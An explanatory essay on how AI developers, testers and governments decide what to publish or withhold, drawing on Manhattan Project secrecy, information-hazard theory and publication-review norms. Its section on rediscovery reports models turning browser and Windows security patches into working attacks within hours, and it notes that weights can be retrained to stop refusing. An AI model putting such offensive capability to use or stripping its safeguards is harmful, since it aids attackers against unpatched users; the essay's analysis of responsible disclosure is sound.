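# Disclosure and confidentiality among the many organisations that develop AI

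## Who holds AI knowledge, and who can decide to keep it secret

Disclosure in artificial intelligence is the set of choices that developers, testers and governments each make about what to publish, whom to tell in private and what to withhold. A few companies, usually called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hold most of the important knowledge, but far from all of it. They rent computing power from cloud companies and buy chips from suppliers such as Nvidia, and both can guess the size of a training run from the orders. They hire contractors to write and grade training data. Outside testers, including government institutes, probe models before release. Universities and open-source projects also train models and find flaws in other developers' models, and they mostly publish both the models and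 the flaws.

A developer's most valuable asset is usually its model weights, the billions of numerical settings that training adjusts until the model's outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and can also alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing requests. If the developer lets anyone download the weights, the model is an open-weight model, whether or not the data and code are also public. The weights of a closed-weight model stay on machines that the developer owns or rents, and customers use the model through a service.

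Model weights are only one of the things worth hiding or publishing. The gains and losses below are typical, but a particular release can turn out differently.

| Information | Who usually holds it | Who gains from its release | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Frontier developers; cloud suppliers, whose machines store them; open-source projects | Rivals, researchers, people who want to adapt the model, people who want it without safeguards | The developer; victims of misuse |
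| Training methods | Developers' research staff; universities | Rivals and academics | The developer, whose lead shrinks |
| Training data | Developers; data contractors; open-source projects | Researchers; writers checking whether a developer used their work | The developer, if lawsuits follow; people whose private details are in the data |
| Capability results (what a model can do in tests) | Developers; outside testers; government institutes | Customers, regulators, the public; rivals, who learn what is possible | The developer, if the results alarm people; the public, if they point attackers to a use that works |
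| Flaws | Whoever finds them, including academics and users | Developers with the same flaw; attackers, until a fix arrives | Users of the unrepaired model |
| Safeguards | Developers; testers; some contractors | Other developers, who can copy them; outsiders judging whether they suffice; attackers | The developer and its users, if the detail helps attackers |
| Incidents | Developers; affected customers; cloud suppliers | Other developers, who can avoid a repeat; victims; regulators | The developer, through liability and bad press |
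| Plans | Developers; chip and cloud suppliers; investors; governments that developers brief | Rivals; officials and citizens who need time to prepare | The developer, in negotiations and in the race to launch |

In most rows, several organisations hold the same knowledge, so any of them may be able to disclose it and none can keep it secret alone. The developer is among those who would lose in nearly every row, while most of the people who would gain have no say in the decision.

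### Secrecy under one authority

The standard example of large-scale technical secrecy is the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Army took it over in June 1942. Army officers decided who could join, how much each person learned, how staff marked documents, and what happened to people who revealed secrets.

Clearance required a background investigation, but officials could grant it despite security concerns if they considered the person important enough. In June 1943 a counterintelligence officer reported that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, might still have a connection to the Communist Party. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ordered his clearance the next month anyway. Groves wrote in the order that Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project", according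 to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

Quist writes in *Security Classification of Information* that people with clearance received information only if they needed it for their job, and only as much as the job required. A committee of civilian scientists adopted this "compartmentalization" in 1940, largely to persuade the armed services that academics could keep secrets, though the Army gets the blame for it. Quist records that it caused a significant delay in at least one instance and allegedly almost led to an uncontrolled chain reaction at the Oak Ridge uranium plant.

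Officials also graded the information itself, and by November 1945 the project's manual sorted it into Top Secret, Secret, Confidential and Restricted. Staff often broke the handling rules, and usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act, the US law against passing on defence secrets. Agents investigated more than 1,500 leaks, most of them apparently careless talk, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). The project's own historians thought that secrecy rested mainly on patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, and much less on the threat of punishment. Officials believed in 1944 that they had stopped any substantial espionage, but Aftergood (2014) points out in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that they were wrong. Spies obtained secrets from the programme even though it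 was run in wartime by one commander, with an army to guard it.

Congress made the controls permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called Restricted Data. It covered nearly everything about making atomic weapons, producing their fuel, or generating power from it. Ordinary classification begins when an official decides that a piece of information qualifies. On the usual reading, Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone produces it, without any such decision. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in Physics World, says more cautiously that the statute was open to that interpretation. The rule covers private citizens too. Quist notes that a researcher without clearance could originate Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it. Anyone who passes such data on with intent to injure the United States, or to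 give a foreign nation an advantage, can go to prison for life under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*.

Officials have mostly kept such information secret by asking people not to publish it. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* refused a similar request. The government won a preliminary injunction against its article, then dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. According to Quist, this is the only time the government has gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party that would not comply. Even this unusually strong statute could not keep the information secret once a second publisher had it.

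### Secrecy by agreement

Physicists had tried to manage the secret themselves before the Army arrived. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that a uranium nucleus split by one neutron might release more than one. Each split could then set off others, and the chain reaction might drive a bomb. He wanted laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark to stop publishing on the subject. Authors would still send papers to journals to record who discovered what and when, but editors would delay printing them and the laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately.

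The plan to withhold papers nearly worked. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history of the episode, describes how Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but later agreed to abide by the majority. Columbia asked the *Physical Review* to hold the university's papers. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

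That left Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris. Szilard had written to them in February, promising a cable if he and his colleagues agreed on any steps. Fermi wrote two days later about the competition but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. When the request arrived, Joliot turned it down because he disliked secrecy on principle. His team also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If someone else published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also thought private copies would probably reach Germany anyway. An American news release made things worse by wrongly claiming that the Washington group had already found the same neutrons.

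On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed. The Columbia physicists had already given up on secrecy and released their own papers.

Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the bomb project, attributes Joliot's refusal to one American letter in the *Physical Review*, submitted before all the Americans had joined. Weart's longer list of reasons, based on cables and participants' recollections, is more convincing. Most of these reasons were sensible for a man who could not know what the other laboratories would do, and a better-timed letter might not have changed them.

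A year later, many of the same people succeeded in holding back papers on fission. In spring 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, obtained the backing of the National Research Council and wrote to the editors of American journals. An editor who was unsure whether to print a paper on fission sent it to Breit, who circulated it to a small subcommittee and reported its verdict. Withheld papers were to be published eventually with their original dates. Nobody had to take part, and Smyth reports complete cooperation.

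Szilard had meanwhile talked colleagues into holding back two important results. One was a measurement by Fermi and Herbert Anderson showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and would therefore suit a reactor. Fermi lost his temper at the idea of hiding it, and gave way only when a senior colleague asked him. German scientists measured the same quantity badly, abandoned carbon, and never obtained enough of the heavy water they needed in its place. The other was a paper by Louis Turner of Princeton that predicted the element now called plutonium. How much either omission hindered Germany is guesswork, and Weart says only that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The secrecy was also incomplete. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter in which Berkeley scientists, who had not seen the connection with fission, reported the first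 step towards plutonium.

Breit had advantages Szilard lacked. France was falling to the German army, and physicists who would have refused six months earlier now felt they were at war. He also needed only American editors to agree, and nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal's office.

The method had a peacetime trial in cryptography, the study of codes. The US Patent Office had ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It withdrew the order in 1978 after protests. A study group of academics and the general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, then proposed a milder system in which authors could send the NSA a manuscript when they submitted it to a journal. The agency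 could ask for changes or a delay, and an author who objected could request a review by a five-member committee. Neither authors nor publishers had to comply.

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that by 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found security implications in two, and that the parties settled both cases. Davida, a member of the study group, dissented. He thought basic research was too hard to separate from knowledge directly useful in real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would become a step towards a compulsory one. The NSA, by contrast, worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through while the journal and the agency reviewed it at the same time. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law review article that called for legislation, concluded that the scheme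 had failed.

The count of 46 cannot settle the argument, because an author determined to publish could choose not to submit. Wallerstein also had doubts about copying the scheme elsewhere. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together. They produced fewer than 100 papers a year, and one agency, the NSA, understood all of the papers. AI has far more researchers, many of them employed by competing firms, and no agency is in the position the NSA held.

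### The tools that remain

Governments can classify their own AI work and the work contractors do for them. No US statute makes private AI research secret from the moment it is created, so everyone else relies on weaker means of keeping it secret.

The most common way to keep AI knowledge secret is a contract called a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids a person or organisation to pass on specified information. Developers ask employees, contractors and testers to sign NDAs. An NDA does not bind people who have not signed it, and the developer may have to sue after the information has already leaked.

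Trade secret law applies to some of the people who hold AI knowledge. It protects information that has commercial value because it is secret, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue someone who steals the information, but not a rival who works out the same method independently. In AI, several laboratories are often pursuing the same idea.

A developer can use technical limits to keep a model's weights secret without going to court. It can store the weights on guarded servers, give employees access only to the files their jobs require, and sell access through a service that provides the model's outputs but not its weights. These measures no longer keep the weights secret once someone has copied the file.

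Professional custom provides some restraint. A researcher may hold back a dangerous result, or warn a developer about a flaw before publishing, because colleagues expect it. But custom offers little protection when one well-placed group disagrees, as Joliot's did in 1939 when it published nuclear fission results that other physicists had asked it to withhold.

Export controls come closest to giving the state a veto over disclosure. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more computing operations, with a presumption of refusal for countries outside a list of friendly ones, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS also warned cloud providers that helping certain foreign companies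 train such a model could make them accomplices to a violation. The Trump administration later chose not to enforce the rule, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

In June 2026 the government went further and directed Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company statement reproduced in The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Officials treated the model itself as the controlled item and giving someone access to it as an export, which Mayer Brown calls a novel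 legal theory. No government had previously caused the suspension of general access to a model, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, and paying subscribers had Fable 5 back by early July. The order worked because one company could switch the service off. Nobody could do that to an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, and an order about access cannot conceal training methods that other people already know.

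Disclosure laws limit what developers can keep secret. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain incidents to the state. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, so they still initially decide what to withhold.

### Profit, security and embarrassment

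Organisations keep AI knowledge secret for at least three reasons. The first is profit, since a company that publishes its training method gives rivals something it paid for. The second is security, which covers information that would help someone do harm, such as a reliable way to get weapons advice out of a model. The third is to avoid embarrassment. If a safeguard failed the week after its developer praised it, and the developer has since repaired it, news of the failure would damage the developer's reputation but would not help attackers.

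Motives for secrecy are hard to tell apart from outside, and people guess wrong. Szilard patented his chain-reaction ideas in the 1930s to control their use, and he persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Leading British physicists suspected that he wanted money. In 1939 he learned of a telegram saying that Joliot's experiments were secret. He assumed that Joliot was just guarding his priority, as scientists ordinarily do, which didn't address Szilard's worry about bombs.

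A company can also have several reasons for withholding information from a single document. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Readers could not tell how much each reason contributed to the omissions. An internal report on a failed safety test could easily contain a commercially valuable training detail, a prompt that attackers could reuse, and proof that managers knew of the problem before launch. The company could remove the training detail and the prompt and publish the rest, if it were willing to.

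US classification rules are meant to separate the motives for secrecy. President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. No comparable rule governs what a company marks "confidential", and a single sentence in an NDA can cover all three kinds of secret.

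## Estimating what a disclosure would do

An organisation with mixed motives for secrecy can still ask what would happen if the information came out. The risk that spreading true information will cause harm, or help someone cause it, is usually called an information hazard, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Information Hazards* (2011). Bostrom warned that people easily overlook these hazards because they are often subtler than physical threats.

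A decision-maker can judge a disclosure by asking, in order, what the information enables, who already has it, who could use it, whether defenders would gain more than attackers, how soon others would find it anyway, and whether anyone could undo the release. For example, researchers at a frontier developer might discover a cheap extra round of training that makes a model much better at turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and want to publish a paper about it.

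### What the information enables

Bostrom sorted information hazards by what spreads. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing people's attention to potent information they could already have looked up. Some of the damage done by the French estimate of neutrons per fission in 1939 came from the attention it drew.

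The imaginary paper discloses data (the training recipe) and an idea (that a short, cheap round of training is enough), and because it comes from a leading developer, it would also draw attention to the whole subject. Cutting the recipe removes only the data. A rival would still learn that a cheap method exists, and so that searching for it is worthwhile.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives the fullest method for estimating the effects of publishing a paper. It advises researchers to compare several possible disclosures, because insights, code and trained models help different people. A new insight helps capable attackers, who can write the code themselves. Code helps less skilled attackers, and a trained model helps those who can't afford to train one. Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend judging the whole line of research a paper belongs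 to. For example, when OpenAI held back part of its GPT-2 text generator in 2019, some critics objected that its output was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, but later models were already starting to become easier to steer.

### Who has it already, and who could use it

One of the two main factors Shevlane and Dafoe give on the attackers' side is "counterfactual possession", meaning that the attacker would get the knowledge even if the researcher kept quiet. An attacker might discover it independently, get it from other attackers, or read it in someone else's paper.

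They think a researcher deciding whether to publish should ignore the possibility that another laboratory is about to publish. If every laboratory treated that as a reason to publish, all of them would. The researcher should instead ask what decision she would want the whole field to make. This is good advice for a body that sets rules for a field, but it is less convincing for a single developer that cannot bind its rivals, because a rival's forthcoming paper does reduce what the developer can achieve by staying silent.

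The second factor is how well attackers can use the research. They have to notice the paper and understand it, and they may also need money, equipment or skills that it doesn't supply. Defensive research can help them too, since a published design for a fake-text detector shows a forger what to avoid.

Together, these factors mean that a disclosure most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. A well-funded intelligence service may already have the method, and an amateur may not be able to follow the paper. Ready-made attack code widens the zone to include the amateur, while an insight that only a handful of scientists could have had widens it to include some very capable groups. A developer shouldn't dismiss the risk just because the best-resourced state could discover the method itself, since many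 other attackers could not.

AI models have made disclosures usable by people with less expertise. Anthropic says that a shortage of reverse-engineering expertise used to be the main obstacle to turning a published fix into an attack, and that frontier models have largely removed it. Someone with access to such a model may likewise be able to use a paper that they could not have applied on their own.

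### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Defenders may also already have the knowledge, or be unable to use it. Warning them about a technology's one obvious misuse adds nothing to what they know, whereas news of a particular weakness can be very valuable if the technology has many hidden misuses.

Shevlane and Dafoe add three factors that apply only to defence:

- **Resources for finding a solution.** How many more people would work on the problem after the disclosure?
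- **Availability of a solution.** Would a small change remove the weakness, or is it built into the system? Can defenders detect the attack, and would detecting it be enough? Some attacks overwhelm any defence.
- **Cost of spreading the solution.** A website's owner can fix the site for everyone at once, but nobody can change every door lock in a city that way. People also adopt some fixes more readily than others.

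The more harm is at stake, the larger the effect of disclosure, whether it helps or hurts. Publishing a flaw in Facebook therefore matters more than publishing the same flaw in a small website.

In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but publishing such findings was the custom in his own field. Knowledge about nuclear weapons favours attackers over defenders even more, since a centrifuge design helps a country enrich uranium but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

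Software flaws are unusually well suited to disclosure. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Someone else would probably have found the flaw anyway. AI researchers who defended open publication in 2019 borrowed their arguments from software security, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that those arguments carry over to AI.

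Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social life. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They were exploiting people's trust in voices they recognise, which nobody can patch like a software flaw or would want to remove.

Detection has its own problems. Attackers can train their systems to evade a detector. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a fake news generator, found that once they removed the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to spot. Catching fake voices might mean monitoring everyone's calls. The defenders are also often large technology companies with many AI researchers, who are the people most likely to have had the insight already.

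Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They didn't count cases, so this is a reasoned guess. They also considered only deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of science, so a paper could still be worth publishing even if it made misuse worse.

The software custom may not work even for AI research on hacking, where someone can patch the code under attack. A patch also discloses the flaw, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, and the model built working attacks from eight of them. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, it built eight attacks that took full control of the machine. It produced the first demonstration against Windows within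 31 minutes, and the slowest of the eight full attacks took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Companies usually need longer than that to install a patch, because they have to test it and may have to shut systems down.

Anthropic was testing its own model, and most of the Firefox patches did not yield an attack. But other developers' models can now do similar work. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into one-click attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published those fixes but had not yet shipped them to users. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The difficulty of spreading a solution, which looked low for software in 2020, now deserves more weight.

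In the imaginary case, browser makers would benefit from knowing that attacks on their patches are about to become easier, because they could ship fixes sooner after publishing them. They could do this without the training recipe, which attackers would need for their attacks.

### How soon someone else would find it

Withholding a result keeps it from others only until one of them finds it. Suppose that *n* organisations can each rediscover it independently, at a constant rate of *r* times a year. The chance that none of them has found it after *t* years is e<sup>−nrt</sup>, and the expected time until the first one does is 1/(nr). At a rate of 0.2, the expected time is five years with one organisation and six months with ten.

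Six months is only an average. With ten organisations, there is an even chance that at least one succeeds within about four months, and roughly a one-in-seven chance that none does within a year.

The formula assumes that organisations work independently, which is doubtful in AI. Developers hire one another's staff and read the same papers. They may also all be wrong about how hard a problem is. Suppose that *r* is equally likely to be 0.38, because the result is easy, or 0.02, because it is hard. The average is still 0.2, but the expected wait for ten organisations rises from six months to about 2.6 years. The longer average wait is not much comfort to the developer, because the expected wait is only about three months if the result is easy.

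Independence also fails when one organisation learns from another. If an employee leaves with the method, or a product shows that it works, other organisations can rediscover it sooner. Some developers also train models on a rival model's outputs, which is called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is weaker at hacking than the leading American models. A developer that mostly copies shouldn't count fully towards *n* until there is something to copy.

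AI tools probably raise *r* as well. Security researchers have usually given software makers up to 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, partly because they assumed nobody else had found it. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security expert Himanshu Anand says that this assumption no longer holds.

For any particular result, *r* is a guess. Researchers have at least measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and estimates, for each day, the age of the closed model that the best open-weight model has plausibly matched. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later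 tested a Z.ai model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Who estimated it | Open-weight model | Skills compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day since January | General | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
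| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

A developer that keeps its weights private can therefore expect about half a year to pass before the public can download a comparable model. The ten-organisation calculation gave the same figure, but this is a coincidence that depends on the chosen rate of 0.2.

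The trend is unclear. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag has risen from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, while AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking has fallen from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI thinks its figure may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking skill it saw in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well below the newest closed models.

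These lags describe whole models, which combine many discoveries. Rivals might find one training trick much sooner or later than they match a whole model. Developers of the closed models were also usually selling access to them during the lag, so rivals could study the outputs. Rivals might take longer to catch up if a developer stayed completely silent.

Half a year is useful only if defenders use it. A browser maker could change how it ships updates in that time, but a hospital that depends on old equipment may be no safer by the end.

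### Whether anyone can undo the release

A developer that runs its model as a service can add safeguards later or close the service. AISI points out that releasing the weights permanently removes these options. A published training recipe is just as hard to withdraw. A developer that waits can usually still publish next month, so waiting has the advantage when the earlier answers leave the decision close.

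The advantage is smaller if attackers already have the information. Each month of silence then leaves their targets without a warning, and publishing later won't reverse the harm.

In the imaginary case, the developer should probably warn browser makers privately at once, withhold the recipe, and set a date a few months away to reconsider. Whether to issue a public warning is harder to decide, because it would reach every company that installs patches slowly but would also reveal to rivals that the cheap method exists.

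### When any one holder can publish

The discussion so far has assumed that only one organisation decides whether to publish. If several have made the same discovery, any of them can publish it, so the one most optimistic about the effects of publishing decides for all of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to groups acting too often, even if everyone wants only the common good. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the problem to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

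Suppose that publication would do more harm than good, and that each of *n* organisations independently has a probability *p* of misjudging this and publishing. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If *p* is 0.1, this chance is 10% for one organisation and about 65% for ten.

Here too, the chance depends on how often the ten make their mistakes together. It falls back to 10% if they all rely on the same faulty risk assessment and so make the same mistakes, and rises to 100% if their mistakes never coincide.

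The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. Suppose a disclosure would be useful, but any of ten parties, including lawyers, contractors and business partners, could block it. If each wrongly objects 10% of the time, the chance that someone blocks it is again 65%. Armstrong says people who can block a disclosure should raise their estimate of its benefit, just as people who can act alone should lower theirs. AI developers face both problems, because several may hold the same dangerous result, and a useful safety report may need approval from everyone who has a confidentiality agreement covering part of it.

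Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists three ways for a group to avoid the curse: deciding by a joint procedure, talking to one another before acting, or deferring to what the others believe or do. In the ten-organisation example, requiring at least six organisations to favour publication would cut the chance of a wrongful release from 65% to about one in 7,000. Breit's 1940 committee on fission papers was a joint procedure of this kind.

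That improvement again assumes independent mistakes. A group whose members share an interest in silence can vote many times and be wrong every time.

The essay *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people already have strong reasons to conform, including loyalty, lawsuits and the fear of losing a promotion. One of its examples of good unilateral action is Daniel Ellsberg's leak to the press of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss Ellsberg, and concede that universal conformity might not have improved history. But they argue that the curse could still be real, and could have done good by offsetting too much pressure to conform.

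A reader's comment on the essay explains that the Ellsberg case is different because most of the people who chose not to leak the papers had taken part in the conduct the papers revealed, so they weren't neutral judges of the public interest. Nor is a developer neutral when it decides whether outsiders should hear about its failed safeguard. Deference makes sense for the training recipe in the imaginary case, where each developer may simply have misjudged the danger, but it is a poor rule for warnings that would embarrass the people one would defer to.

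Another commenter advises, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." This works well for deciding whether to build something dangerous. It helps less with disclosure, because consulting others already reveals the information, though a person can still discuss a finding within a trusted group before publishing it.

Armstrong thinks that existing institutions often handle the curse. A chemist who finds a promising but possibly harmful molecule can pass it on, because later drug trials are meant to catch the harm. He worries most about rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and in 2016 he expected future AI to involve all three. AI is more regulated now than it was then, but nothing like a drug trial tests a published training method before people use it.

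### The general case for openness and for restraint

Openness allows outsiders to check a developer's claims without asking the developer. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and reproduced some of the company's other results. But on CAISI's own private software test, GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

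Openness also spreads power. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) writes that many people are justifiably afraid of letting a small group create human-level AI and choose its values. Open-weight models reduce dependence on that group, since users can run them privately and no supplier can change or withdraw them. Published research also helps outsiders see what laboratories are working on.

Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web reports in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach by OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do.

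Reasons for restraint include that difference in speed, the permanence of publication, and competition between developers. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, warns that sharing code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the race to build advanced AI. A developer with only a small lead might then be unable to win if it used any safety method that slowed it down or limited its model.

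Bostrom assesses different kinds of openness separately. He expects more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, and thinks openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good in the long term too. He says the long-term value of openness about code and science may depend on whether one aims to benefit people alive now or gives equal weight to future generations.

The arguments for openness are strongest for test results and evidence of failed safeguards, because outsiders need these to judge a developer. They are much weaker for something like the recipe in the imaginary case, because publishing it would give attackers a tool and tell the public little more than a warning and a test score would.

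## Deciding whether and how to publish research

People usually ask whether a paper is dangerous only when its authors have nearly finished it and want credit for it. Publication review raises the question earlier and gives someone other than the authors a say in the answer. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, gives one of the fullest accounts of how to do this in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) and a draft guide.

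### The steps of a review

The review begins when someone proposes the project. The lead researcher writes down what the work would let people do, who might misuse it, and what money, skill and equipment they would need to do so. Most projects should pass within minutes, because researchers will avoid a review that holds up harmless work. In its guide, Partnership on AI asks researchers to imagine regretting publication a year later and to say why, and then to imagine regretting that they hadn't published. The second exercise is easy to skip because people blame reviewers for releasing harmful papers far more often than for withholding useful ones.

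Researchers can often change a project with little effort if it causes concern at this stage. They might test their method on a harmless subject, or keep the risky experiments separate from the start so that they can leave those out later.

Someone outside the team reads the draft before it goes to a conference or a public preprint server. The authors know the method best, but they rarely have training in risk assessment. The outside reader mainly needs to understand the harm, so a paper on designing proteins needs a biologist. Partnership on AI suggested a shared pool of such experts, who would sign NDAs so that companies could consult them without informing rivals.

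The reader and the team then choose among five options, which they can combine.

| Choice | What outsiders get | When it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Paper, code, data and any trained model | Most research | Nobody can take it back |
| Omission | The finding, without the most harmful details | The harmful part is separable | Readers work out the missing part |
| Delay | Nothing until a date or event | Defenders can use the time | A rival releases the same thing first |
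| Private circulation | Everything, for chosen people | The people who can reduce the harm are known | Vetting is hard, and copies leak |
| Withholding | Nothing | The harm is large and no defence is in sight | The work gets no outside criticism, and others rediscover it |

A team can choose quite precisely what to leave out. It can publish an insight without the trained model, or release code that trains a model on a single processor but not the code that spreads the training across hundreds. A delay can last until a safeguard is ready, until another group is about to publish, or until a fixed date, which is the hardest of the three to extend without anyone noticing.

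Sharing research privately works best when someone is clearly responsible for fixing the problem, as with a flaw in a named product. Partnership on AI points out that nobody has that responsibility for a method that makes realistic fake video, because the weakness is in human eyesight. The researchers who developed the method could tell others who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to do that work.

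Researchers who delay publication also risk losing credit. To protect its claim, a team can publish a cryptographic hash of its paper, a short string of characters computed from the text. The string reveals nothing useful about the contents, but once the paper appears, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text existed when the hash was published. Partnership on AI also suggests a log of accepted but delayed papers, which researchers could show to employers. In 1940, Breit's committee similarly promised physicists that it would print withheld papers with their original dates.

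The last step is to set a date for reconsidering the decision and name the person who must do it. Otherwise, a temporary delay becomes permanent because nobody has a reason to revisit it.

### Who should carry out the review

Partnership on AI made six recommendations in 2021, two for each of three groups. It asked individual researchers to report more in their papers, including the motivation, the likely consequences and the computing power used, and to make discussion of consequences a normal part of research. It asked research leaders, such as laboratory heads and managers, to review consequences earlier in a project and to commend people who identify harmful ones. It asked conferences and journals to judge how seriously authors have considered the consequences, and to set up a separate process to decide whether a paper is too risky to publish as it stands.

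The last two recommendations sensibly separate the review of a paper from the assessment of its risks. If reviewers rejected papers because of the risks that authors listed, authors would list fewer. Partnership on AI therefore wants ordinary reviewers to reward a thorough discussion of risks, and a panel from several disciplines to assess the danger independently. It also wants the amount of discussion to match the size of the advance, so that a paper making a small advance in face recognition can cite an earlier discussion of surveillance. It admits that this gives authors a reason to play down their contribution, and that a published list of possible misuses could guide attackers.

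The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit that held two workshops with Partnership on AI in May 2020, had already made six proposals of its own. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) called for:

- tools for publication decisions, such as expert panels and a record of papers rejected as too risky
- extra pages for negative results
- a network of peers who would consider a model's effects on people in different social positions
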